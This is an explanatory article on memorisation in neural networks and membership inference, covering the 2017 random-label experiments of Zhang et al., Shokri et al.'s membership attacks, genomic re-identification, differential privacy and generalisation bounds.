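# Memorisation in neural networks and membership inference: the 2017 findings of Zhang et al. and Shokri et al., and the case for formal privacy guarantees

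## Background: overfitting, membership and why membership can be private

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. Memorisation occurs when the network gets a particular example right only because that example was in its training data. Membership inference means trying to work out from a trained model's behaviour whether a particular record was in that data. Two 2017 papers shaped research on both. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks can fit labels chosen at random, and Reza Shokri and colleagues showed that a model's answers can reveal whose records it was trained on. Together, the papers raised the practical question of whether anyone who trains a model on personal data should use a method with a mathematical privacy guarantee.

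### How a classifier learns

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 photographs of skin, each with a dermatologist's label: mole, melanoma or eczema. The clinic sets aside 2,000 and trains a network on the other 8,000. The network's parameters start at random values, so its first answers are guesses. The training program feeds in a few photographs at a time and computes the loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. It also computes the gradient, which shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss. It adjusts the parameters slightly and moves on to the next few photographs, usually going through all 8,000 many times.

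For each photograph, the trained network produces a vector of confidence values, one per class, which add up to 1. A vector of (0.07, 0.90, 0.03) assigns 7% to mole, 90% to melanoma and 3% to eczema. The network predicts the class with the highest value. Training accuracy is the share of the 8,000 training photographs that the network labels correctly. Test accuracy is the same share for the 2,000 photographs not used in training, and it estimates how well the network will do on new patients. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two, so a training accuracy of 99% and a test accuracy of 85% give a gap of 14 percentage points.

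Confidence values contain information that accuracy figures don't. Training continues to reduce the loss on an example after the network classifies it correctly, which moves the network's confidence in the correct label towards 1. The network might classify a photograph of a melanoma from the training set with a confidence of 0.99, and a very similar one from a new patient with 0.80. Both predictions are correct, but anyone who sees the confidence values has a clue about which photograph was in the training set.

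### Overfitting, memorisation and membership

A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data from the same source. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, measure this as the expected loss on a new record minus the expected loss on a training record, averaged over possible training sets. The generalisation gap expresses the same idea in terms of accuracy. Both measures are averages over many records, so they do not describe any individual record.

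Memorisation concerns one example. The usual definition comes from the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, and Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of the subject, adopt it as their formal starting point. For an example *i*, when the measure of performance is accuracy:

memorisation of *i* = Pr[correct on *i*, trained with *i*] − Pr[correct on *i*, trained without *i*]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. Suppose the clinic trains 100 networks with a certain odd-looking melanoma in the data and 100 without it. If 95 of the first hundred label it correctly and 15 of the second hundred do, its memorisation score is 0.80. For a textbook mole the counts might be 99 and 98, giving a score of 0.01, because the network can learn to label it from the other moles in the data.

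A record is a member if it was in the training set, regardless of what the network learned from it. The unusual melanoma and the typical mole are both members, though the networks memorised only one of them.

A small gap therefore does not rule out memorisation. If a network memorised 40 of the clinic's 8,000 photographs, those 40 would add only half a percentage point to its training accuracy, too little for anyone to notice in the gap. Usynin and colleagues list earlier works that defined memorisation as the generalisation gap, and reject that definition partly because an average cannot identify the individual examples. An attacker also does not strictly need memorisation in Feldman's sense, because a network may label a photograph correctly whether or not it trained on it, but with higher confidence if it did.

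### When membership is a secret

Membership in a dataset matters when the criterion for inclusion is sensitive. If a hospital trains a model to suggest drug doses using only its cancer patients' records, anyone who can establish that a colleague's record was in the training data learns that the colleague has, or had, cancer. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives essentially this example, with a model for choosing a medicine's dosage or finding the genetic basis of a disease. Yeom and colleagues point to medical studies that compare patients with healthy volunteers, where the difference between the groups could expose a person's condition.

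The attacker in these examples already holds the record, or enough of it to feed to the model, and learns only whether the record was in the training data. This is a narrower threat than an attack that extracts unknown text or images from a model. How much membership reveals about a person depends on the dataset. It reveals a great deal if the dataset holds an addiction clinic's records, but very little if it covers nearly everybody in a country.

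### The precedent in genomics

Geneticists ran into the problem before machine-learning researchers did. A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of people who have a disease with that of people who do not, at hundreds of thousands of positions where people commonly differ by a single letter. Researchers used to publish the frequency of each variant in each group, assuming that averages hide individuals. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* that this assumption was wrong.

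Their test needs three things: the DNA profile of the person in question, the averages for the pool, and the averages for a reference population of similar ancestry. At any one position a person carries zero, one or two copies of a variant, so their own frequency *Y* is 0, 0.5 or 1. The test asks whether *Y* lies closer to the pool's average *M* or to the reference average *Pop*:

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

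Suppose the reference frequency is 0.300 and the person's is 0.5. In a pool of 50 people, that person's DNA shifts the expected average from 0.300 to 0.304, so D is about 0.004. At a single position, random variation among the other 49 people is much larger than this shift. Over hundreds of thousands of positions, the random variation largely cancels out, while the person's DNA always shifts the expected average towards their own value. The test statistic, which is the mean of D divided by its standard error, grows with the square root of the number of positions.

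Homer and colleagues checked this on real DNA mixtures, one from 41 people and another from 47. They then diluted such mixtures with DNA from 184 more people, until some individuals supplied well under 1% of the total. In every mixture of more than forty people, the test identified all the contributors and produced no false positives. The false positives in two-person mixtures were relatives of the contributors, who share some of their DNA. The test separated contributors from other people just as clearly when the number of DNA positions was cut from about 500,000 to 50,000. These were laboratory mixtures, not published study results, but the test uses only averages, and the team concluded that summary statistics do not fully hide who took part.

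The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran public databases of such averages. According to NIH (2008), it removed the files from the public part of its databases on 25 August, four days before the paper's publication date. It then required an application for access until November 2018, when it reversed this policy. In NIH's *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018), officials judged the risk to participants low and the benefit of open access large, though they favoured extra protection for studies of isolated populations or of rare or stigmatising traits. NIH knew of no reported case in which anyone had matched a person to a study this way, except in research designed to show that it was possible.

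Ten years after the attack was shown to work, NIH still had not identified a victim. This is some reason not to assume that demonstrated membership attacks often lead to harm, although a successful attacker would have little reason to report one. NIH has since been stricter about models than about averages. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (NIH, 2025) treats a generative model trained on restricted genomic data as a derivative of that data, and allows researchers to share it only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved. NIH's stated reason was that such models may memorise and leak their training data. In a broader data policy proposed that December, NIH (2025) listed genomic summary results among the types of data that typically should not need access controls.

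### Why a model cannot keep quiet about everyone

One privacy standard that may seem natural is that a model should reveal nothing about any individual. The statistician Tore Dalenius set out a standard of this kind for published statistics in the 1970s. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) quotes his definition, under which a disclosure has taken place if the release makes it possible to determine a value "more accurately than is possible without access". Computer scientists call the corresponding aim the Dalenius goal, which is that nobody should learn anything about a person from access to a database that they could not have learned without it.

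Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that no useful database can meet this goal. In her example, exact height is sensitive, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. An attacker who has heard that the American radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out her height, although the remark alone reveals little. The attack works whether or not Gross's own height is in the data.

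The general proof has the same structure. A useful release provides answers that outsiders could not have predicted. Somebody who has seen the data can turn those answers into a key, use it to encrypt a secret about a person, and give the attacker the encrypted message. The attacker cannot read the message until the release is published, but can then rebuild the key and decrypt it. Only releases from which users learn nothing new are immune to this attack. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, admit that the attacker in this argument is "arguably contrived", and they warn against concluding that the study of disclosure should stop. They argue that any promise of privacy must account for what the attacker already knows.

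Even an ordinary prediction model can reveal information about people who were not in its training data. Shokri et al. imagine a model whose training uncovers a strong correlation between visible traits and a genetic predisposition to some disease. Anyone who knows of the correlation can look at a stranger and infer something about the stranger's genome. Leaving the stranger out of the training data would not prevent this, because the correlation holds for the whole population. A prediction model has to support such inferences to be useful.

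Researchers therefore ask the narrower question of what a model reveals about its members beyond what it reveals about everybody else from the same population. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) counts an unwanted inference as a breach of privacy only if including the person's data caused it. This standard leaves out some of what people ordinarily mean by privacy, since someone whose insurer infers an illness from a statistical pattern may feel just as exposed as someone whose own record leaked. However, a useful model can meet this standard, and researchers can test by experiment whether it does.

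### Scoring an attack

Yeom and colleagues turn the narrower question into a game. A model is trained on a set of records drawn from a population. A coin flip then decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh one from the population. The attacker also gets access to the model, the size of the training set and a description of the population, and has to guess which kind of record it received. Both kinds must come from the same population, so that the attacker can do better than chance only by using the model. If the members were all older documents and the non-members all newer ones, an attacker could score well by guessing dates, and the score would not be evidence of leakage.

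Suppose an attack faces 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. It calls 600 of the members "member", and wrongly says the same of 200 non-members.

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate, or recall | Share of members that the attack calls members | 600 / 1,000 = 60% |
| False-positive rate | Share of non-members that the attack calls members | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| Precision | Share of "member" verdicts that are right | 600 / 800 = 75% |
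| Membership advantage | True-positive rate minus false-positive rate | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
| AUC | Chance that a random member scores above a random non-member | 0.70 |

The last figure, the AUC, is the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counted as half. The attack flags the member and clears the non-member with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and gives both the same verdict with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. The AUC is therefore 0.48 + 0.44/2 = 0.70, where 0.5 would be chance. Most attacks produce a score instead of a verdict, and the attacker chooses how high a score must be to call a record a member. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but also identifies fewer members. The AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, so it can look mediocre even when the attack identifies a few people with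 near certainty.

Precision depends on how many non-members are in the pool. If both rates stay the same but the pool has 100,000 non-members, the attack raises 20,000 false alarms against the same 600 correct calls, and precision falls from 75% to about 3%. An attack that looks strong on a balanced test may therefore be of little use for finding a few hundred patients in a whole city.

### Differential privacy and the order of events

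Dwork responded to her own impossibility result by replacing the absolute guarantee with a relative one, differential privacy. It guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a fixed factor. Any harm that might follow from releasing a model is therefore nearly as likely if a given person stays out of the data as if they take part.

The guarantee limits only the effect of a person's own record, so the data may still reveal things about that person in other ways. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) gives the example of a mother and son, Ada and Byron, who both join a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's own entry can have only a limited effect on the result. But Byron inherited genes from her, so his entry also carries information about her, and the survey may reveal more about her health than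 the limit on her own entry suggests. The guarantee still holds for each record, even when records are related. The same dependence appeared in an attack when Homer's test flagged relatives of people in the mixture.

Differential privacy dates from 2006, a decade before the two findings that made memorisation in neural networks a prominent subject. In July 2016, a preprint by Martín Abadi and colleagues described DP-SGD, a practical way to train networks with differential privacy. The method limits how far any one example can move the parameters at each step, then adds random noise. Shokri and colleagues released their preprint in October 2016 and Zhang and colleagues released theirs in November, and both papers were formally published in 2017. The remedy was therefore already available when the two papers appeared, and they are relevant to it because of what they showed about networks trained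 without it.

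## Training on random labels: the experiments of Zhang et al.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took image datasets on which neural networks already did well, replaced every label with one drawn at random, and trained the same networks on the result. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "aeroplane". Because the new labels have nothing to do with the images, a network can fit all of them only by storing, in some form, which label goes with which image. The networks fitted the random labels almost as easily as the true ones, although the team had expected training to fail or slow down greatly.

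### The design

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. It has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The largest experiments used ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Two of the network types, Inception and AlexNet, are convolutional: they apply the same small filters across the whole image. The others were multilayer perceptrons, an older and more general design that treats the pixels as a plain list of numbers. The small Inception network for CIFAR-10 had about 1.65 million parameters, or 33 per training image.

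Zhang and colleagues trained these networks on six versions of the data:

- **True labels:** the original dataset.
- **Partly corrupted labels:** each label is replaced, with a chosen probability, by a random class.
- **Random labels:** every label is random.
- **Shuffled pixels:** one fixed rearrangement of the pixels, the same for all training and test images.
- **Random pixels:** a different rearrangement for each image.
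- **Gaussian noise:** no photographs at all, only random pixel values with the same mean and variance as the originals.

The network, the optimiser (stochastic gradient descent, described above) and its settings stayed the same. The random labels stayed fixed, so each image had the same label on every pass. If a network does well on new images when trained on true labels and no better than chance when trained on random ones, the explanation has to involve the data, because nothing else differs.

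| Network and dataset | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron with one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 50.51% |
| Perceptron with one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | Random | 99.34% | 10.61% |
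| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

No run in the table used the explicit regularisers discussed below. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the networks trained on random labels learned nothing useful for classifying new images. The ImageNet network still reproduced about 1.2 million random labels, with settings nobody had tuned for the task.

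Training on random labels took longer than training on the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The loss stayed high for the first few passes through the data and then fell quickly. Networks also fitted images of random pixels and Gaussian noise, and began to do so sooner than with randomly labelled photographs. Zhang et al. suggest this is because noise images differ from one another more than two photographs of cats do, which makes it easier to give each one its own label.

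The experiments with partly corrupted labels are the most informative for privacy because they show that a model can make useful predictions and still memorise individual records. The networks fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set, wrong labels included, at every level of corruption, while the test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of guessing. At intermediate levels, a single network had learned the real pattern well enough to classify many new images correctly and had also memorised thousands of wrong labels.

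### Turning the regularisers on and off

A regulariser is any addition to training meant to discourage overfitting. A common view held that regularisers kept large networks from memorising their data. Zhang and colleagues tested three: data augmentation, weight decay and dropout. Data augmentation alters the training images slightly on each pass, for example by cropping or flipping them. Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero. Dropout switches off randomly chosen internal units of the network at each step.

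Regularisers helped only moderately on true labels. The small Inception network scored 89.05% on CIFAR-10 test images with random cropping and weight decay, against 85.75% with neither. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where Inception V3 scored 77.84% with all three regularisers and 59.80% with none. Data augmentation alone raised accuracy to 72.95%, recovering most of the difference. Even 59.80% is far above chance for a problem with 1,000 classes, so the networks could generalise without regularisers.

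The harder test was whether regularisers would stop a network from fitting random labels.

| Network and dataset | Regulariser | Training accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Weight decay | 100% |
| Perceptron with three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | Weight decay | 100% |
| Perceptron with one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | Weight decay | 99.21% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Weight decay | Failed to converge |
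| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random cropping | 99.93% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Flips and rotations | 99.28% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Weight decay | 87.81% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Weight decay and dropout | 91.18% |

The two data-augmentation runs needed more passes and a change to one of the training settings. Otherwise the regularisers made little difference, except in AlexNet, which failed to fit the random labels when trained with weight decay. Zhang et al. reported this failure without explaining it. With weight decay and true labels, AlexNet fitted its training set perfectly and scored 77.36% on test images, slightly better than without weight decay. In that one network, then, weight decay prevented the memorising of noise but still allowed learning. This single exception does not overturn the paper's general conclusion that explicit regularisation is neither necessary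 for good generalisation nor sufficient by itself. But it is a reason not to conclude that networks will fit noise however they are trained. Differential privacy, discussed later, provably limits how well a network can fit noise.

### Why the usual explanations fail

Statistical learning theory explains generalisation through bounds. A typical bound is a theorem stating that, with high probability, a model's error on new data exceeds its training error by no more than some penalty. The penalty depends on a measure of complexity and shrinks as the training set grows. A bound is vacuous if its penalty is so large that any error rate would satisfy it.

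A complexity measure that depends only on the network and the training procedure takes the same value for true and random labels. When trained on random labels, the small Inception network has a generalisation gap of about 90 percentage points, so any valid bound based on such a measure must be at least that large. The same bound applies when the network is trained on true labels, where the actual gap is 14 points, so it is too loose to be useful there. Zhang and colleagues applied this argument to three standard measures.

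**Rademacher complexity** measures how well a class of models can fit coin flips. For a class *H* of models that output values between −1 and 1, and a fixed set of inputs x₁, …, xₙ, it is

R(H) = E_σ [ sup over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and E_σ is the average over all such flips. The sum is large when the model's outputs agree with the flips. (The "sup" is the best agreement that any model in the class can achieve.) A class with a single model has a complexity of zero, because its outputs agree with random flips half the time. A class with two models, one always answering +1 and the other always −1, can do a little better by picking whichever answer came up more often. With four inputs its complexity is 0.375, and with 10,000 it is about 0.008. A class that can match every pattern of flips has a complexity of 1, however many inputs there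 are.

The random-label experiment comes close to measuring Rademacher complexity directly. The networks fitted random labels almost perfectly, so their Rademacher complexity on these datasets is probably close to 1, and the resulting bound is vacuous. The argument has a small gap, because the experiments used ten or 1,000 classes and a few random labellings, while the definition uses two classes and averages over all labellings. Zhang et al. expected the same behaviour on two-class problems, and no later finding gives much reason to doubt it.

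**VC dimension** is the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Generalisation bounds based on it are useful only when the training set is much larger than this number. If a class can fit arbitrary labels on the entire training set, its VC dimension is at least as large as that set, so these bounds are not useful.

**Uniform stability** is a property of the training procedure instead of the class of models. A procedure has uniform stability β if replacing any one example, in any training set, changes the loss on any input by at most β. The expected generalisation gap is then also at most β. But "any training set" includes sets with random labels, for which the gap in error rate was about 0.9. So β must be at least about 0.9, and the bound for true labels can be no lower. This argument doesn't apply to weaker definitions of stability that depend on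 the actual data, though Zhang and colleagues noted that theorists had found them difficult to use.

In the experiments, gradient descent reached functions that fit random labels, with the same settings as for the true labels. This rules out the simplest version of the argument that a network's full range of possible functions is irrelevant because gradient descent may reach only a small and well-behaved part of it.

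### A small network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network can fit arbitrary labels without being deep or unusually large. For any *n* distinct inputs, each a list of *d* numbers, and any *n* target values, some two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights outputs exactly those values.

The network first reduces each input *z* to a single number by taking a weighted sum of its entries, with a list of weights *a*. It then passes this number through *n* units. Unit *j* subtracts a threshold bⱼ and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise, an operation called a rectified linear unit (ReLU). The network's output is a weighted sum of the units:

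c(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·z − bⱼ, 0)

There are *d* weights in *a*, *n* thresholds and *n* output weights, which makes 2n + d. The proof has three steps.

1. Choose *a* so that the *n* inputs give *n* different sums. This is always possible, because for each pair of distinct inputs only a thin slice of the possible choices gives them equal sums, and a finite number of such slices cannot cover the whole space. Number the inputs so that the sums increase: x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ.
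2. Place one threshold just below each sum, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. Input *i* then activates units 1 to *i* and none of the later ones.
3. Solve for the output weights in order. The first input activates only the first unit, so its target value determines w₁. The second activates the first two units, and since w₁ is already known, its target determines w₂. The same step works for every later input, because xᵢ − bᵢ is positive and the equation for wᵢ never requires division by zero.

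In matrix terms, the equations form a triangular system with no zeros on the diagonal, and such a system always has exactly one solution.

Take the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels 1, 0 and 1. With a single number as input, *a* can simply be 1. The equations are:

- Input 1: 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2.
- Input 2: 1.5 × 2 + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6.
- Input 3: 2.5 × 2 + 1.5 × (−6) + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10.

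The network with weights 2, −6 and 10 reproduces all three labels. If the third label were 0 instead, only the last weight would change, from 10 to 8. The network acts as a lookup table for the three inputs, and its outputs elsewhere are arbitrary. For an input of 4, it outputs 7, although every label is 0 or 1.

For CIFAR-10, whose images the team cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels, the construction needs about 102,000 weights to assign any chosen number to each of the 50,000 images. The small Inception network has 16 times as many parameters. The theorem does not apply directly to Inception, and it proves only that suitable weights exist. The evidence that gradient descent can find such weights comes from the experiments.

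### Which of the many solutions training finds

A network with so many parameters can fit its training data in many ways, some of which generalise much better than others. Zhang and colleagues looked for clues in a simpler case, the linear model, which predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs. When such a model has more weights than training examples, infinitely many sets of weights can usually fit any given labels exactly.

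It is predictable which of the solutions that fit the labels gradient descent will find. Each step adds a multiple of some training input to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they are always a combination of the training inputs, and only one such combination fits all the labels exactly. That combination is also the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights, so gradient descent favours small weights even without a regulariser.

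The preference for solutions with small norms can work well. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a closely related method called kernel regression fitted the training labels exactly and misclassified only 1.2% of test images. However, the norm does not predict how well a solution generalises. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the images, the norm rose from about 220 to 390, yet the test error fell by half, to 0.6%. They concluded that the preference for small norms is only a small part of the explanation for generalisation.

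### The reply of Arpit et al.

The random-label result could be taken as evidence that networks also fit real data by memorising it. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested this stronger reading within months, in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They accepted that networks can fit noise, and compared how networks behave when learning noise and real data. If networks memorised both by brute force, the two kinds of training should look alike.

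One experiment tested whether some examples are easier to learn than others. The team trained a perceptron for a single pass through the data, repeated this from 100 random starting points, and recorded how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. When noise replaced the images, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. If the network stored examples like a lookup table, none would be consistently easier than another, so the differences on real data point to shared patterns that some examples fit better than others. Results for real images with random labels fell in between, which suggests that networks use some of the structure in images even when the labels are meaningless.

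Another experiment measured how strongly each training example affected the loss later in training. For a small network trained on 1,000 reduced MNIST digits, a minority of the real examples had a large effect, while nearly all examples did when the data was random. Adding more examples slowed training in both cases, but much more when the data contained noise. A new photograph of a cat is partly redundant once a network has seen many cats, whereas the network has to store each new piece of noise separately.

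The most direct evidence that networks learn common patterns first and memorise exceptions later came from datasets in which 20% to 80% of the labels were random. During training, accuracy on correctly labelled validation images (held out from training) peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. Over the same period, the network's decision boundaries became more intricate. The team measured this by counting the images for which a change too small for a person to notice could change the class the network assigned.

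Arpit and colleagues also revisited the regularisers, training networks on true and random labels at many strengths of each. They found that dropout in particular could hold down accuracy on random labels while reducing accuracy on real ones only slightly. A tuned regulariser could therefore slow memorisation considerably. This is compatible with the finding of Zhang and colleagues that, in most cases, networks could still fit noise with a regulariser at its usual strength. AlexNet's failure to fit random labels with weight decay is an example of the effect that Arpit and colleagues measured.

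This reply is convincing against the claim that networks treat real data as a lookup table, but it is much less reassuring about privacy. The team defined memorisation informally, as the behaviour of networks trained on noise, and its experiments used small networks and simple datasets. A network that learns patterns first may still memorise the examples that don't fit them. The results hint at this, since some real examples were consistently hard to learn and a minority had an outsized influence on training. In a medical dataset, those examples could be the patients with unusual conditions.

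### How the puzzle stands now

Zhang et al. ended their 2016 paper by arguing that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which these enormous networks are simple. Within months, *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave a measure that at least distinguished true labels from random ones. It used a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of result dating from the 1990s, for a network whose weights are drawn at random around the trained values each time it makes a prediction. The bound's penalty term depends on how far this distribution of weights is from one fixed before training, and therefore on what the network learned from the data.

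They tested it on MNIST, reduced to two classes (digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9), with 55,000 training images. For networks trained on true labels, the bounds on test error ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. The actual error of the randomised networks was about 3%, so the bounds were loose, but they were not vacuous. For random labels the distance from the starting distribution, measured by a quantity called the KL divergence, was 201,131, compared with 5,144 for the same architecture on true labels. The penalty is roughly the square root of that distance divided by twice the number of examples:

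√(201,131 / (2 × 54,999)) ≈ 1.35

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound for random labels is vacuous. It should be vacuous, because the network had learned nothing that applied to new images.

Later bounds rely on compression. If a trained model can be encoded in *K* bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on new data is at most

training error + √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

A rough calculation shows why memorisation affects this measure. If a network trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images compresses to 10,000 bits, its penalty is about 0.26. If it instead reproduces random labels for all 50,000 images, its compressed code must contain all the information in those labels, because anyone with the images could use the network to recover them. Each label is one of ten classes and takes 3.32 bits, so the labels take about 166,000 bits in total and the penalty is at least 1.07.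 The network therefore cannot be compressed enough for the bound to be useful.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reports a compression bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) extended such bounds to language models, deriving bounds on the gap between training and test loss that shrink as models grow, provided that the training data grow in proportion. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, obtained tighter bounds for models with billions of parameters. In their method, a "student" model generates candidate training text, and a "teacher" model trained on real data selects which of it to train the student on. The student can be rebuilt from a list of these selections, which is short where the two models' predictions already agree.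 When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, correctly predicting gradual overfitting.

These guarantees may not apply to a deployed model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that many of them hold only for a randomised or compressed version of the network, and may not be true of the original. The bounds of Qiu and colleagues likewise cover the student, not the teacher trained on real data.

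*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews other research on benign overfitting, in which a model fits noise in its training data without losing accuracy on new data. In certain linear models, the fitted function splits into a smooth part, which makes the predictions, and a "spiky" part, which fits the noise at individual training points and has almost no effect elsewhere. In double descent, a related finding, a model's test error may fall as the model grows, then rise until the model is just large enough to fit all its training data, and then fall again. On this account, a model can memorise individual labels without losing accuracy, so good test results are not evidence that it hasn't memorised them.

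When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) republished their paper as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, they turned the experiment into a general test, arguing that a good measure of generalisation must give different results for true and random labels. They added a short survey of progress, including the PAC-Bayes bounds and double descent, and judged that a full mathematical account was still a long way off. They also removed the sentence about the missing formal measure from their conclusion.

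Wilson thinks the puzzle was always overstated. He writes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He argues that PAC-Bayes and compression bounds, which rest on decades-old ideas, pass the 2021 test. Other models also behave the way neural networks do. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, fits partly corrupted CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still classifies many new images correctly. Even a polynomial with powers up to 150 behaves this way if higher powers are penalised more heavily. It draws a smooth curve through orderly data and can still pass through every point of pure noise. Wilson thinks such a model needs only great flexibility and a bias towards simple solutions.

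Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the preference for simplicity itself needs explaining. A theorem in classical theory connects the simplicity of a whole class of models to good generalisation, whatever the data. The newer accounts concern the simplicity of one trained model, which depends on the language used to describe it. Compression bounds are valid, but they are tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code. That depends on the data, so the explanation assumes that real datasets contain simple patterns.

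The two sides are answering different questions. Wilson is right that there are now formal measures under which large networks trained on real data are simple, and the 2016 paper said such measures were missing. Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that these measures can show that a trained network is simple but don't explain why training on photographs or text produces a compressible one. The dispute matters less for privacy, because every bound in it concerns average error, which, like the generalisation gap, can be small even when a network has memorised individual records.

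### From capacity to privacy

The networks in the random-label experiments certainly memorised their data. The small Inception network gives an image its random label about 100% of the time when trained on that image and about 10% of the time when trained without it, so every image has a memorisation score of about 0.9. The experiments therefore show that ordinary networks have the capacity to memorise an entire training set and that ordinary training can make them do so.

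The random-label experiments do not establish how much a network memorises when the labels are true. An image's memorisation score is how much more likely the network is to classify it correctly when trained on it than when not. With true labels, the average score should be close to the generalisation gap, which was 14 points for the same network, because accuracy on images left out of training should be about the same as test accuracy. An average of 0.14 might mean that the network had fully memorised one image in seven, or that every image had a slight effect on its own prediction. Telling these apart would require training networks with and without particular images, as researchers did in later work on real data.

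The experiments also did not test whether an outsider could recover anything. Zhang and colleagues had the training labels and compared the network's answers with them. An attacker who sees only a model's correct answer to a photograph of a cat has to work out whether the model trained on that photograph or has learned to recognise cats.

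## Experiments on single examples: what networks memorise in real data

The random-label experiments left open whether networks trained on true labels memorise a few examples completely or many examples slightly. Researchers have since measured memorisation of individual examples in two ways. Some compare networks trained with and without a particular real example. Others plant an artificial secret in the training data and test whether the trained model assigns it a higher probability than similar secrets that were not in the data.

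### Leaving one example out

Feldman's memorisation score, defined in the background section, is a leave-one-out measurement. If 95% of networks trained with a photograph of a bobsled label it correctly, and 30% of networks trained without it do, the photograph's score is 0.65.

Computing the score directly for a whole dataset is infeasible because training involves randomness, so estimating each probability takes many runs. A standard error of 0.1 requires about 100 training runs without each example, or about five million runs for 50,000 images.

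Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, made the measurement affordable by using every training run for every example. (Zhang had also led the random-label experiments.) Their method has three steps:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a network on it.
2. Repeat this thousands of times, with a new random subset each time.
3. For each example, find the share of correct answers among the networks that trained on it, and subtract the share among the networks that did not.

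They trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, 2,000 on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. About 2,800 of the CIFAR-100 networks trained on any given image and 1,200 did not, which keeps the standard error of each score below 0.02. Even with this shortcut, training all 2,000 ImageNet networks would have taken more than 11 years on a single machine with eight graphics processors, at about 50 hours per network.

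The shortcut also measures a slightly different quantity, the effect of adding an example to part of the dataset rather than to all the rest of it. If an odd photograph resembles only one other, that other will be missing from 30% of the subsets, so the estimated score may be higher than the true leave-one-out score.

About 32% of ImageNet training images scored 0.3 or more, and 18,099 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 images scored above 0.25. Memorisation played a much smaller role on MNIST, where handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. Images scoring near 0 were typical of their class, while those scoring near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

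*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) found a similarly uneven pattern on CIFAR-10, the dataset used in most of the random-label experiments. It compared a convolutional network with two transformers, a newer design that now dominates language modelling. In all three networks, a small subset of the images had very high scores.
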